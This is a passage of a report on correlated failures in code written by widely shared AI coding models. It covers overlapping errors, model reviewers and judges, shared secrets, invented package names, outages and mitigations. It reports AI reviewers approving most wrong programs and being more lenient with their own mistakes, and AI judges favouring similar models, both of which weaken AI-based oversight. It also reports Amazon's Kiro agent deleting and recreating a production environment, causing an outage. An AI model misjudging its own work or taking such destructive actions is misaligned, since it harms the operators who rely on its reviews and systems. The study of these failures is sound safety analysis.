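However, two agents that fail the same request may have made different mistakes, and some requests were harder than others. A request may also have left out something the hidden tests checked, since language models wrote the requests from those tests. In earlier trials, two models had never solved about a fifth of the requests. But the agents did only slightly worse on those than on the others, so unclear requests probably don't explain most of the overlap.

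### Reviews by the same model

An organization could ask a coding model to review each change before accepting it. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 109 pairs of programs from each of the ten models. Each pair contained a wrong answer and a correct answer to the same request. Each model reviewed all 2,180 programs and could run tests during the review.

Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, accepted fewer of them but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at telling the two apart, accepting 77% of the wrong programs and about 92% of the correct ones. If a program has a 10% chance of being defective before review, approval by Claude Opus 5.5 lowers that chance only to about 8.5%.

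Several models were more lenient with their own mistakes. The three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. If a program it wrote has a 10% chance of being defective, its own approval lowers that chance to about 9.2% at best. The researchers had removed information identifying the code's author from each project's history, so the leniency probably came from something in the code.

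Models may also be lenient with other models that make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Chance agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. The score is therefore 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree.

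Nine models then judged other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation arose because the similar models were often more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a model from Meta 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Meta model 51%.

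Goel and colleagues separately compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the same is true of code, then as models improve, a reviewing model will become more likely to miss the mistakes that other models still make.

The study used exam questions and found a correlation but did not establish its cause. Its measure also treats every question as equally hard. In Jo and colleagues' example, two models answer the hard questions independently, but with four options per question they would score about 0.15 instead of 0. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main reason for the trend among better models.

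### Whether a different reviewer catches more

People often recommend having a different model review the code. In *AI monocultures*, Friedman, the chief executive of the code-review company Qodo, warns that a model reviewing its own code will miss whatever it missed when writing it. He recommends a separate review tool but adds that changing vendors may not help if the models have similar training data. His essay states the worry clearly, but it contains no data, and his company sells review tools.

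*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a version of this recommendation on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them code, with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude, and on code alone Claude scored slightly higher.

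The mixed pair also tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected for independent reviewers with those detection rates. Some of the excess may come from errors that are hard for any reviewer to find.

These counts are all uncertain. An automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found. Claude's three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best round. Song also had no raw output to check the records of Claude's reviews against.

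*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could rewrite the draft program but not run it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed every test.

| Author of the draft | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

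Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 wrong drafts, while Codex repaired 21 of them. Each repaired three of Claude's ten wrong drafts, but Codex also broke 13 of Claude's correct programs. Ten drafts are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the draft. Claude's success with Codex's drafts may mostly reflect how well Claude solves such problems itself.

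Models trained to criticize code may do better. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by McAleese and others in which such models caught more bugs than people working without help. The models also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with the models did so less often than the models alone.

### The same scanner everywhere

If ten organizations run the same security scanner with the same rules, they will get the same result on the same pattern of code. A flaw that no rule describes will pass all ten scans, so ten scans are no more likely to catch it than one. A missing permission check is often a flaw of this kind, because a general-purpose scanner has no information about which customers should be able to see which records.

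However, it's also easy to improve all ten scans at once. When Invicti added rules to its scanner for the placeholder secrets that models repeat, every customer who used those rules could find the secrets. Separate reviewers would each have had to learn about them.

### Checks with different blind spots

The best reason to doubt that all approvals will fail together is that many checks don't depend on a coding model's judgement. People write a scanner's rules, usually to describe known flaws, so the rules won't necessarily miss the mistakes the model tends to make. A type checker, which rejects code that uses one kind of data where another belongs, applies the same rules whoever wrote the code. These tools can catch a mistake the model makes every time, if it breaks one of their rules. But the sample login key in the opening example would pass a type checker because it's valid text.

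A specification written by a person can reveal mistakes that no general rule covers. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) used ten real bugs to test whether models could work out expected results from a written requirement without seeing the code. The models' answers agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. This suggests that a model can write tests that are more independent of the code if it works from a specification, though ten bugs is a small sample.

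Such tests can also reject correct code. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the specification alone, only 30% to 56% of the test sets passed the developers' correct code. Developers who see many false alarms may start to ignore them.

Information from outside the model can help even when it is brief. In the sequences of 20 requests, Cuadron and Gupta also tried telling the agent after each failed request that verification had failed, without saying why, and allowing one repair. The average share of sequences completed rose from 51% to 59%. But some repairs broke other things, and the share of sequences in which a previously passing test failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

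In the ten-organization example, one different test provides more information than any number of repetitions of the same test. After all ten organizations pass the same test, the chance of a defect is 5.3%. If one of them then passes an independent test that also misses half of defects, the chance falls to 2.7%. If it fails the new test, it can warn the other nine.

Differences between live systems can provide a similar warning. Suppose the defect needs a certain kind of customer record, and each organization has an independent 20% chance of receiving one in the first week. Then there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten fails that week, and on average eight do not. Volunteers' varied systems similarly exposed faults in the Perl packages that the project's own tests had missed.

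Those volunteers report to a shared service, whereas a company may keep a failure to itself. Even if it publishes the details, other companies have to recognize the same defect in code that may look different. And if the condition that triggers the defect reaches every system at the same moment, there are no early failures to serve as a warning.

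## What makes latent defects fail at the same time

A defect can be common without causing many failures on the same day. In the login example, 210 firms had the sample key on a live site when the attacker's script appeared. If all 210 had instead failed at random times over a year, and each had taken three days to recover, fewer than two would have been down on an average day. If the failures had come within a month, about 21 would have been down at once, and if they had come within a day, all 210 would have been.

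A latent defect that is equally common across systems can make them fail at the same time or at different times, depending on how quickly the trigger reaches the affected systems compared with how quickly their owners can repair them.

### Dates and expiring certificates

A calendar date can trigger a defect in every system at almost the same time, because most servers keep their clocks accurate to within a second or so. Suppose a coding model usually writes code that sets an expiry date one year ahead by adding one to the year. The code works until 29 February 2028, when it produces 29 February 2029, which does not exist. Every system that runs the calculation that day could fail.

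Even then, the failures might not all happen at once. Systems that use local time would fail as midnight reached each time zone, so a failure in New Zealand could give California most of a day's warning. A system that runs the calculation only when a customer signs up would fail at the first sign-up of the day. Anyone who suspects such a fault can look for it in advance by setting a test computer's clock forward.

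Expired certificates, by contrast, usually cause failures at different times. A security certificate proves a website's identity to browsers, which warn visitors away once it expires. If a model's usual setup script creates a one-year certificate and never renews it, each site fails a year after installation. If the 210 firms had installed theirs evenly over six months, the failures would also be spread over six months, at little more than one a day. They would fail together only if they had all installed their certificates on the same day or relied on a service whose single certificate expired.

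### Changes to a shared service or library

A hosted service can change for all its customers within minutes. Suppose a payment company stops accepting an old request format that coding models still use. Every shop whose code uses that format loses its checkout at once, although the company can restore the format in one step. If the company had dropped the format for a few customers at a time, it could have stopped after the first complaints, before the other shops were affected.

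A new library release usually spreads more slowly than an update to software that updates itself, because each project installs the release on its own schedule. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its security software, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed about 8.5 million devices by then. Computers that were offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected.

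Customers' systems can also fail together when a service they share stops working. In October 2025, an AWS outage began when a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which operations happen, erased the network address of the database service DynamoDB in one region (Hall, 2026, *AI code quality*). Hall stresses that the published cause was a defect in AWS's automation, not AI-written code. The outage lasted 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

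When a service fails, its customers' systems go down even if their own code is sound, but a shared flaw in generated code could prolong the outage. If a coding model usually writes programs that retry failed requests immediately and without limit, thousands of customers' programs could flood the service as it tries to restart. Waiting a random time before each retry would spread out the load.

### Surges in traffic

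Heavy traffic can expose a defect that has done no harm for months. On 12 November 2026, people around the world lost access to Microsoft's email service for nearly 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to the service. Under enough load, the defect made the servers stop responding. Three ordinary conditions combined to produce that load: some servers were out of service, Teams had moved its traffic to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak.

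Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July update, which ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*. Load tests missed it because it was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested weaker ones. When servers began to fail, automatic systems moved their traffic to the others and overloaded those too. Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* reports that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. Engineers could not simply reverse an update that was months old, and a backlog of requests overwhelmed the servers they restarted.

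A small loss of capacity can make servers with the same defect fail together. In an invented example, a hundred servers share 8,000 requests a second, or 80 each. Each could handle 100, but a defect makes any server lock up when it receives more than 90. If 14 servers are out of service, the remaining 86 receive about 93 each and begin to lock up, and each one that locks up adds to the load on the others. Without the defect, all 86 would have kept working.

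Microsoft says AI agents played no part in its outage, and all the servers that failed belonged to one company. Separate organizations rarely send each other excess traffic, so this kind of cascade would not usually spread between them. They can still get busy at the same time, as online shops do on a major sale day. But a slow database search would overwhelm a shop with a million orders long before one with a thousand. Differences in size and spare capacity would therefore spread the failures over months or years, and each shop would probably blame its own growth.

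### Published vulnerabilities

Attackers can start looking for a security flaw everywhere as soon as someone publishes it, even if the flaw spread slowly. Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, entered the library in 2013 and spread over the following years as organizations installed software containing it. It became public on 9 December 2021, and within days attackers were scanning the whole internet for it.

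PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that became public in October 2026, gives better figures for the speed of an attack. The flaws are in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* cites counts from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. It was unclear at that point how many of these attempts had succeeded.

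Repairs took much longer. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* reports, citing the scanning company Censys, that nearly a week later 11.2 million PHP services had a corrected version and 32.5 million did not. Owners upgraded about 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October, then upgrades slowed sharply. The number of vulnerable services is uncertain, because the version was not visible on more than 60 million others and some suppliers correct a flaw without changing the version number.

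Organizations can also go offline together without a successful attack. After someone leaked details of PHP2Shell a day early, French public administrations, the University of Vienna and others took their websites down until they could install the patches.

If a coding model had written the flaw separately into each website, owners would have no version number to check and might not know that an announcement applied to them. Attackers would also have more work, since they might have to adapt the attack to each site, and this would spread the break-ins over time. An attack that uses a shared secret would hardly be slowed, because the attacker has to do little more than try the secret on each site.

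The closest precedent for shared secrets is a flaw in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. In 2006, a maintainer changed Debian's copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library, and accidentally removed almost all the randomness from the keys it generated. Each computer still made its own keys, but there were fewer than 33,000 possibilities for each type and size of key on a given kind of processor. This is about 15 bits of strength, less than the 20 to 27 bits that Irregular estimated for models' passwords. After Debian announced the flaw in May 2008, anyone could generate all the possible keys and try them. Correcting the library did not change existing keys, so each owner had to replace them.

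Debian's flaw was in one library that many people had copied, so Debian could publish a fix and help owners recognize weak keys. No supplier has a list of the secrets that a coding model has generated, though a security company can compile one, as Invicti did.

### Registration of an invented package name

A newly registered package is available worldwide within minutes, but it harms a project only when a person or an automated tool installs it. In the earlier example, a typical name that all five of Churilov's models invented appeared about 13 times across the thousand firms, or about once a month if spread over a year. Even if every appearance led to an installation, some break-ins would be months apart, and the registry could remove the package after the first report.

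Automatic builds could trigger a latent defect in many projects at nearly the same time. Suppose that many projects list a package name invented by an AI as an optional dependency, which the installer skips if it can't find the package. These projects work normally until an attacker registers the name, and then each installs the attacker's package at its next fresh build. Projects that do a fresh build every day would all install it within a day. Those that install only from a saved list of exact versions would not install it until someone updated the list.

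### Outages linked to AI-assisted changes

AI-generated code did not cause the CrowdStrike crash, Log4Shell or Debian's weak keys. Press reports have linked AI tools to more recent outages, most prominently at Amazon, which disputes much of the coverage.

One of these outages was at AWS in December 2025. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system without human intervention. According to four unnamed people, Kiro deleted and recreated the environment of a service that shows customers their costs. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours and affected parts of mainland China.

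Amazon blames user error, a role with the wrong access permissions, and argues the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It adds that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Both accounts can be true if Kiro chose the deletion and the permissions allowed it. But Amazon's statement does not address whether an engineer working by hand would have made that choice. Jacobs also describes an earlier outage that three employees linked to Amazon's assistant Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

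In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that an early version of an internal document on the outages named changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting about them. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note as listing "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards among the contributing factors.

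Amazon replies that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Part of the disagreement may be about the term "AI-assisted", which can include code that a person wrote on a model's advice. Outsiders would need the incident records to settle the rest, because the meeting note was an early draft rather than the findings of a finished investigation.

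Public records can include disputed causes. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with a summary labelled as AI-generated, attributes outages in both the online store and AWS to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon says that AWS was not involved. Anyone using such entries to count failures of AI-written code would include incidents that, according to the company, did not involve AI-written code.

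Whichever account is right, each of these outages happened within one company. An outdated wiki could mislead many of Amazon's engineers and agents, but other companies' agents would not normally read it.

Such outages may be common. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages caused by AI code. Even if that figure is accurate, it does not show that the outages had the same cause or happened together. If 800 of the thousand firms each had one such outage at a random time during a year, the outages would average about two a day.

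### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, seven large organizations had major outages within five days, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026). They included Microsoft, United Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. The immediate causes differed, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. The FAA had a network malfunction, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

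Some of the outages may still have had a common cause. A spokesperson for US senator Mark Warner's team linked outages at banks and the National Security Agency to security patches that had gone wrong (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). AI models had been finding flaws faster than staff could safely fix them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. A congressional official said organizations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

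A flood of newly found flaws would cause more failures across many systems even if no two patches had the same fault. Suppose a hundred firms each install two patches a month, and each patch has a 1% chance of breaking something, for an average of two failures a month. If the flood raises the number of patches to fifty per firm, the average rises to fifty failures, even if testing is as careful as before. The press accounts blame haste and volume, and do not identify a fault that the patches shared. If coding models wrote some of the patches, those might have shared faults too, but there is no public evidence that they did.

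### Why a real case could go unrecognized

There appears to be no confirmed public case in which separately generated code with the same defect failed in many organizations at once. The Lovable websites don't count, because they all came from one platform. Woodruff, who argues that unreviewed AI code is dangerous, concedes that nobody can name an outage that AI-written code caused. The survey figure suggests that many companies believe they have had such an outage, so they may know of cases they have not made public.

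A shared failure could go unrecognized partly because each victim sees only its own bug. An engineer who repairs a missing check has little reason to ask whether a coding model left out the same check in other systems, and may not know that a model wrote the code. Break-ins are especially hard to connect because victims may discover them months apart.

The trigger can also hide the defect. If a thousand shops' checkouts failed when a payment company changed its service, most people would blame the payment company. They would be partly right, but few would ask why so many shops had written the same outdated request.

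In the login example, 126 firms fail together. Suppose, using invented percentages, that each has a 5% chance of publishing a detailed explanation, and that each published explanation has a 20% chance of mentioning that a coding model wrote the faulty code. Someone would need at least two such mentions to notice a pattern, and the chance of that many is only about 36%, so a failure of this size could easily go unnoticed.

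If similar AI-generated changes had broken tens of thousands of websites on the same morning, the connection would probably have been noticed, because journalists and security companies would have looked for a common cause. The lack of a known case is therefore fair evidence that nothing on that scale has happened. It is weaker evidence about the future. The flawed Log4j code was in use for eight years before the flaw became public, and most of the agent-written code on GitHub is probably less than a year old.

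## Whether shared models are riskier than the human-written code they replace

Programmers were making the same mistakes as one another long before coding models existed, because they learned from the same textbooks, installed the same libraries and copied the same examples from websites. If generated code only replaces copied code, it may not make simultaneous failures more likely, and it may make them rarer if it has fewer defects.

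### One insecure snippet in 180,000 apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, measured how far copied code had spread among Android apps. They collected security-related snippets from Stack Overflow, and a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples marked 1,161 of them as insecure. They then searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play for code with the same structure as the snippets.

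At least one insecure snippet appeared in 196,403 apps (15%), and 180,388 apps (13.8% of the total) contained the same one. It made an app accept any security certificate, so an attacker who intercepted the connection could pose as the app's server. Stack Overflow users had posted warnings about it. In general, developers copied snippets with warnings more often than those without, perhaps because popular snippets attract more comments.

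That one snippet appeared in 138 of every 1,000 apps, while the most common placeholder secret in Invicti's generated applications appeared in 57 of every 1,000. Human copying can therefore spread a flaw at least as widely as some of the best-documented flaws that coding models repeat.

Fischer and colleagues could not prove that the code came from Stack Overflow, since developers and Stack Overflow users might both have copied it from somewhere else. Either way, the apps shared the flaw, but they were unlikely to fail on the same day because an attacker has to intercept connections to exploit it. By contrast, a script can try a known login key on thousands of sites.

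### Comparing people with models

To show that models raise correlation, a study would need to give the same tasks to people and to one widely used model, then compare how often two programs from each source share a defect. No published study appears to do exactly this. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses three old programming-contest problems, with thousands of programs that people submitted before coding models were common and thousands more from fourteen models.

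The study compared groups of human-written and generated programs with the same average failure rate. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, two programs that fail independently should both fail on the same test once in 100 million tests. On a problem called 3n+1, pairs of human-written programs failed together about 60 times as often as that, and pairs of generated programs about three times as often. On Factors and Factorials, at an average rate of 1 in 100,000, human-written pairs failed together about 48 times as often as independence predicts, and generated pairs about 83 times as often. On the third problem, Factovisors, which kind of pair failed together less often depended on the failure rate chosen for the comparison.

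The 3n+1 result seems to come mostly from one human mistake. The problem's input is two numbers that mark the ends of a range. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, so many people probably assumed the smaller number would come first.

A human-written program and a generated one usually failed together less often than two human-written programs or two generated ones. People and models evidently make somewhat different mistakes, so using both may be safer than relying on either alone.

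However, Almeida and colleagues pooled fourteen models, so most of their pairs probably came from two different models. The results are therefore weak evidence about a thousand firms that share one model. *Coding Triangle* and *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* both found that models' errors were more alike than people's.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 submissions to contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning site, from 2019 to mid-2026. Many submissions set a random seed, a number that lets other people reproduce a program's random choices. Programmers usually consider the value unimportant, and 42 has long been popular because of a joke in a novel. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to 92% in May 2026. The chance that two randomly chosen submissions from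 this group both used 42 therefore rose from about 18% to 84%.

Variable names and routine code, such as the steps for loading data, also became more alike, but overall approaches did not. Burtch suggests that people choose the approach themselves and leave the details to the model. People might also leave secret keys and login limits to the model, so this is some evidence that models make code more alike in the details where insecure defaults arise.

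Other changes over those years could have contributed, although submissions with AI-sounding comments were more likely to use 42. Kaggle also rewards contestants for being different, which could have kept their approaches varied. A firm that just wants a working login page has no such incentive.

### How much a lower average has to make up for

If a shared model makes fewer mistakes than human programmers but raises the correlation between failures, whether it is riskier depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. Suppose the harm in a year is the square of that number, so one failure does 1 unit of harm and ten do 100. Expected harm is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean.

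The thousand firms average ten failures a year in both of the earlier cases. If they fail independently, the expected harm is 9.9 + 100, or about 110 units. If they share the habit, it is 909 + 100, or about 1,009 units.

Halving the probability that the model has the habit, from 10% to 5%, halves the average number of failures but leaves about 505 units of harm. To bring the harm down to 110 units, the probability would have to fall from 10% to about 1.1%, which would also lower the average defect rate.

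If harm is proportional to the number of failures, only the average number of failures matters. Both cases then cause ten units of harm, and a shared model with half the defect rate causes five.

The ninefold figure also depends on how the model improves. If the habit stays as likely but only 3.3% of firms fail when it is present, instead of 10%, a bad year has 33 failures instead of 100. The expected harm is also about 110 units, but the average has to fall only about threefold to reach it.

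The Android apps and the 1986 student programs give reason to doubt a more important assumption, that firms with human-written code fail independently. The table shows how the break-even point changes if these firms' failures are already correlated, with the average held at ten a year.

| Correlation with human-written code | Expected harm | Reduction a shared model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 9.2-fold |
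| 0.01 | 209 | 4.8-fold |
| 0.05 | 604 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.091 | 1,009 | None |

If the correlation among human-written programs were 0.05, a shared model with half the defect rate would already be safer. Nobody has measured this correlation across real organizations, so we can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

When there are too few people to make repairs, the total harm can grow roughly with the square of the number of firms that fail at once. If a single team repairs one firm a day, ten firms that fail together lose 55 working days between them (1 + 2 + ... + 10), while a hundred lose 5,050, about 92 times as many.

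Such people already seem scarce. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) quotes a Red Hat executive's estimate that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Some important open-source projects have no maintainers or only a few unpaid ones.

Links between services can have a similar effect. Suppose a firm can keep working if either its usual supplier or a backup is running, and both are among the thousand. If ten of the thousand are down at random, the chance that the firm has lost both is about 1 in 10,000. If a hundred are down, it is about 1 in 100. The same arithmetic applies to customers who would normally switch to another provider.

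Among a thousand unrelated hobby sites, total harm probably grows no faster than the number of sites that fail, and it can grow more slowly when the failures share a cause. If diagnosing a flaw takes ten hours and repairing it takes one, fixing a hundred different flaws takes 1,100 hours, while fixing a hundred instances of the same flaw takes 110, provided the sites' owners share the diagnosis.

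### Whether generated code has fewer defects

The table roughly compares defect rates in the contest programs that Almeida and colleagues collected. It shows the share of programs that failed at least one test, excluding those that failed every test.

| Problem | People | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 48.0% | 4.5% |
| Factovisors | 41.5% | 23.6% |
| Factors and Factorials | 26.4% | 87.7% |

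The models' rate was about eleven times lower on 3n+1, less than two times lower on Factovisors, and more than three times higher on Factors and Factorials. The layout of the output may have caused the higher rate, and a firm would notice a layout error quickly, so that result may exaggerate the danger. The problems are also old and public, so the models may have seen solutions in training.

Other comparisons also have mixed results. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs overall in generated Python solutions than in human ones, but on the hardest tasks the generated solutions had some structural problems that the human ones did not. *Just another copy and paste?* (2024) counted 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code and 302 in Stack Overflow answers, but the difference in vulnerabilities per snippet was not statistically significant.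 The flaws were the same in only 25% of snippets, so switching from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT would have replaced many flaws with different ones.

The comparison can also depend on whether researchers count defects per function or per line. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that generated functions were about half as long as human-written ones. If every function of either kind had one defect, the generated code would have the same defect rate per function but about twice the rate per line.

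There is less evidence about the newest models. Cuadron and Gupta's agents failed hidden tests in 8.6% of submissions, but nobody gave people the same requests for comparison. In Kraishan's older data, Codex had the lowest revert rate of any agent, about half the rate for people. If defects alone explained that difference, Codex's defect rate would be about half that of people, roughly as in the example and well short of a ninefold reduction.

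### One correction for every customer

A provider can also fix a flaw in its model once and improve the code that all its customers receive from then on. If it stops the model from writing the sample login key, none of the thousand firms will get that key in a new login page. A warning on Stack Overflow works only if each developer reads and follows it, and the warnings about the Android snippet evidently did not stop people from copying it.

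This advantage depends on someone noticing the habit and reporting it, and it does not extend to existing code. A provider that corrects habits quickly would still limit how many firms end up with each one in their code. In the squared-harm example, reducing the number of firms that fail in a bad year prevents more harm than an equal reduction in how often bad years occur.

### Using models to find and repair flaws

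The same models can help remove flaws from existing software, whoever wrote it. In the best-known programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic began giving selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos models in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities. The programme started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model.

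Repairs are much slower when volunteers have to make them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had recorded 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some of which had not been reviewed by outside firms, to 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629 of the reported flaws, or about one in eight.

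VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a less favourable count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. But the ledger appears to be incomplete. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in September, so the dashboard's total rose by 208 in about two months. Suspected flaws rose by nearly 12,000 over the same period, so repairs are falling behind on either count.

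Checking the reports also takes up maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess. These reports don't contradict the 94% figure, because they came from a scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers, while the 94% figure is for findings that outside firms reviewed. That figure also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

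Other programmes are adding people as well as models. TechTarget describes Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort by Red Hat and IBM. Its 20,000 engineers are to find flaws and distribute tested patches. The security company Chainguard has committed $50 million and 100 engineers, and wants to take over open-source projects that nobody else maintains.

Like CodeMender, these programmes mainly repair particular flaws in widely used software. They can prevent failures among organizations that run copies of the same library, but they won't find a sample key in a firm's private login page unless the firm has its own code scanned. Firms that do so can act quickly: Anthropic reports that its Claude Security tool helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, largely because companies were fixing their own code. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those flaws came from coding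 models or appeared at more than one company. If a firm scans its code with the model that wrote it, the scan may miss some of the flaws that model tends to introduce, since Cuadron and Gupta found that several models were more lenient with their own mistakes.

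## Measures that reduce shared defects or limit their spread

Besides repairing popular libraries, firms and providers can make shared defects rarer, keep them from going live everywhere at once, or repair them faster. Some of these measures conflict. For example, a firm that waits before installing new software is safer from a bad release but gets security fixes later.

### Safer defaults and checks for known habits

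Software can prevent a repeated mistake by removing the opportunity to make it. For example, a login library can create its own random key. If 90% of the firms in the opening example had used a library that did this, about 13 would have failed together instead of 126.

Someone has to maintain the library, and a model may write its own login code instead of using it. A flaw in the library would also reach every firm that uses it, as happened with Debian's weak keys. A shared library is often still worth using, because its maintainers can publish one fix and owners can check a version number. But no study seems to have measured how much secure templates reduce shared flaws in generated code.

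Firms can also check for the mistakes that their model tends to make. The tables that Kordonsky and colleagues built to predict a site's hidden flaws would be as useful to the site's owner as to an attacker. They list only a handful of likely flaws per site, so a reviewer could check those first. Such a list covers only flaws that a scanner can already detect, and someone has to update it when a new model version tends to make different mistakes.

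### Looking up packages before installing them

A coding agent can check whether a package exists in the registry before trying to install it. These lookups use few resources. Churilov made 14,821 requests to public registries and package databases, sending each at most one per second, and received no server errors.

Checks that a package name is registered reject only names that nobody has registered, and trying to install those would have failed harmlessly anyway. The checks would have accepted the 25 invented names that someone had registered by November 2026, and only packages under those invented names could contain an attacker's code.

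A more useful lookup would also check the package's age and whether anyone has reported it as malicious. Churilov found the malware history of 23 suggested names in OSV, a public database that an agent could also search.

Lookups can also reject correct code, because the name a Python program imports may differ from the package's name. In earlier versions, Churilov had wrongly counted 144 to 207 such mentions per model as invented packages. A tool that made the same mistake would raise false alarms. If it then installed a package under the imported name, it could install whatever someone had registered there.

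Model developers can also use registries. Churilov describes a method that trains a model to stop inventing packages, using the registry to check which names are real. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method treats it as real and the training signal is wrong. This would be uncommon at present because people register few of the invented names.

### Why two vendors may not mean two sets of errors

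Using several coding models helps, but in voting tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the gain was less than half of what it would have been if the models had failed independently. The models' programs differed more in structure than in which tests they failed, so a buyer can't use differences in how the code looks to judge whether models fail independently.

In the earlier example, moving half of the thousand firms to a second model with independent habits lowered the standard deviation of the number of failures from 30 to 21. If the two models' habits have a correlation of 0.5, both models have a bad habit in 5.5% of cases instead of 1%, and the standard deviation falls only to 26. A year with about a hundred failures is then more than five times as likely as with independent habits, but about half as likely as with a single model.

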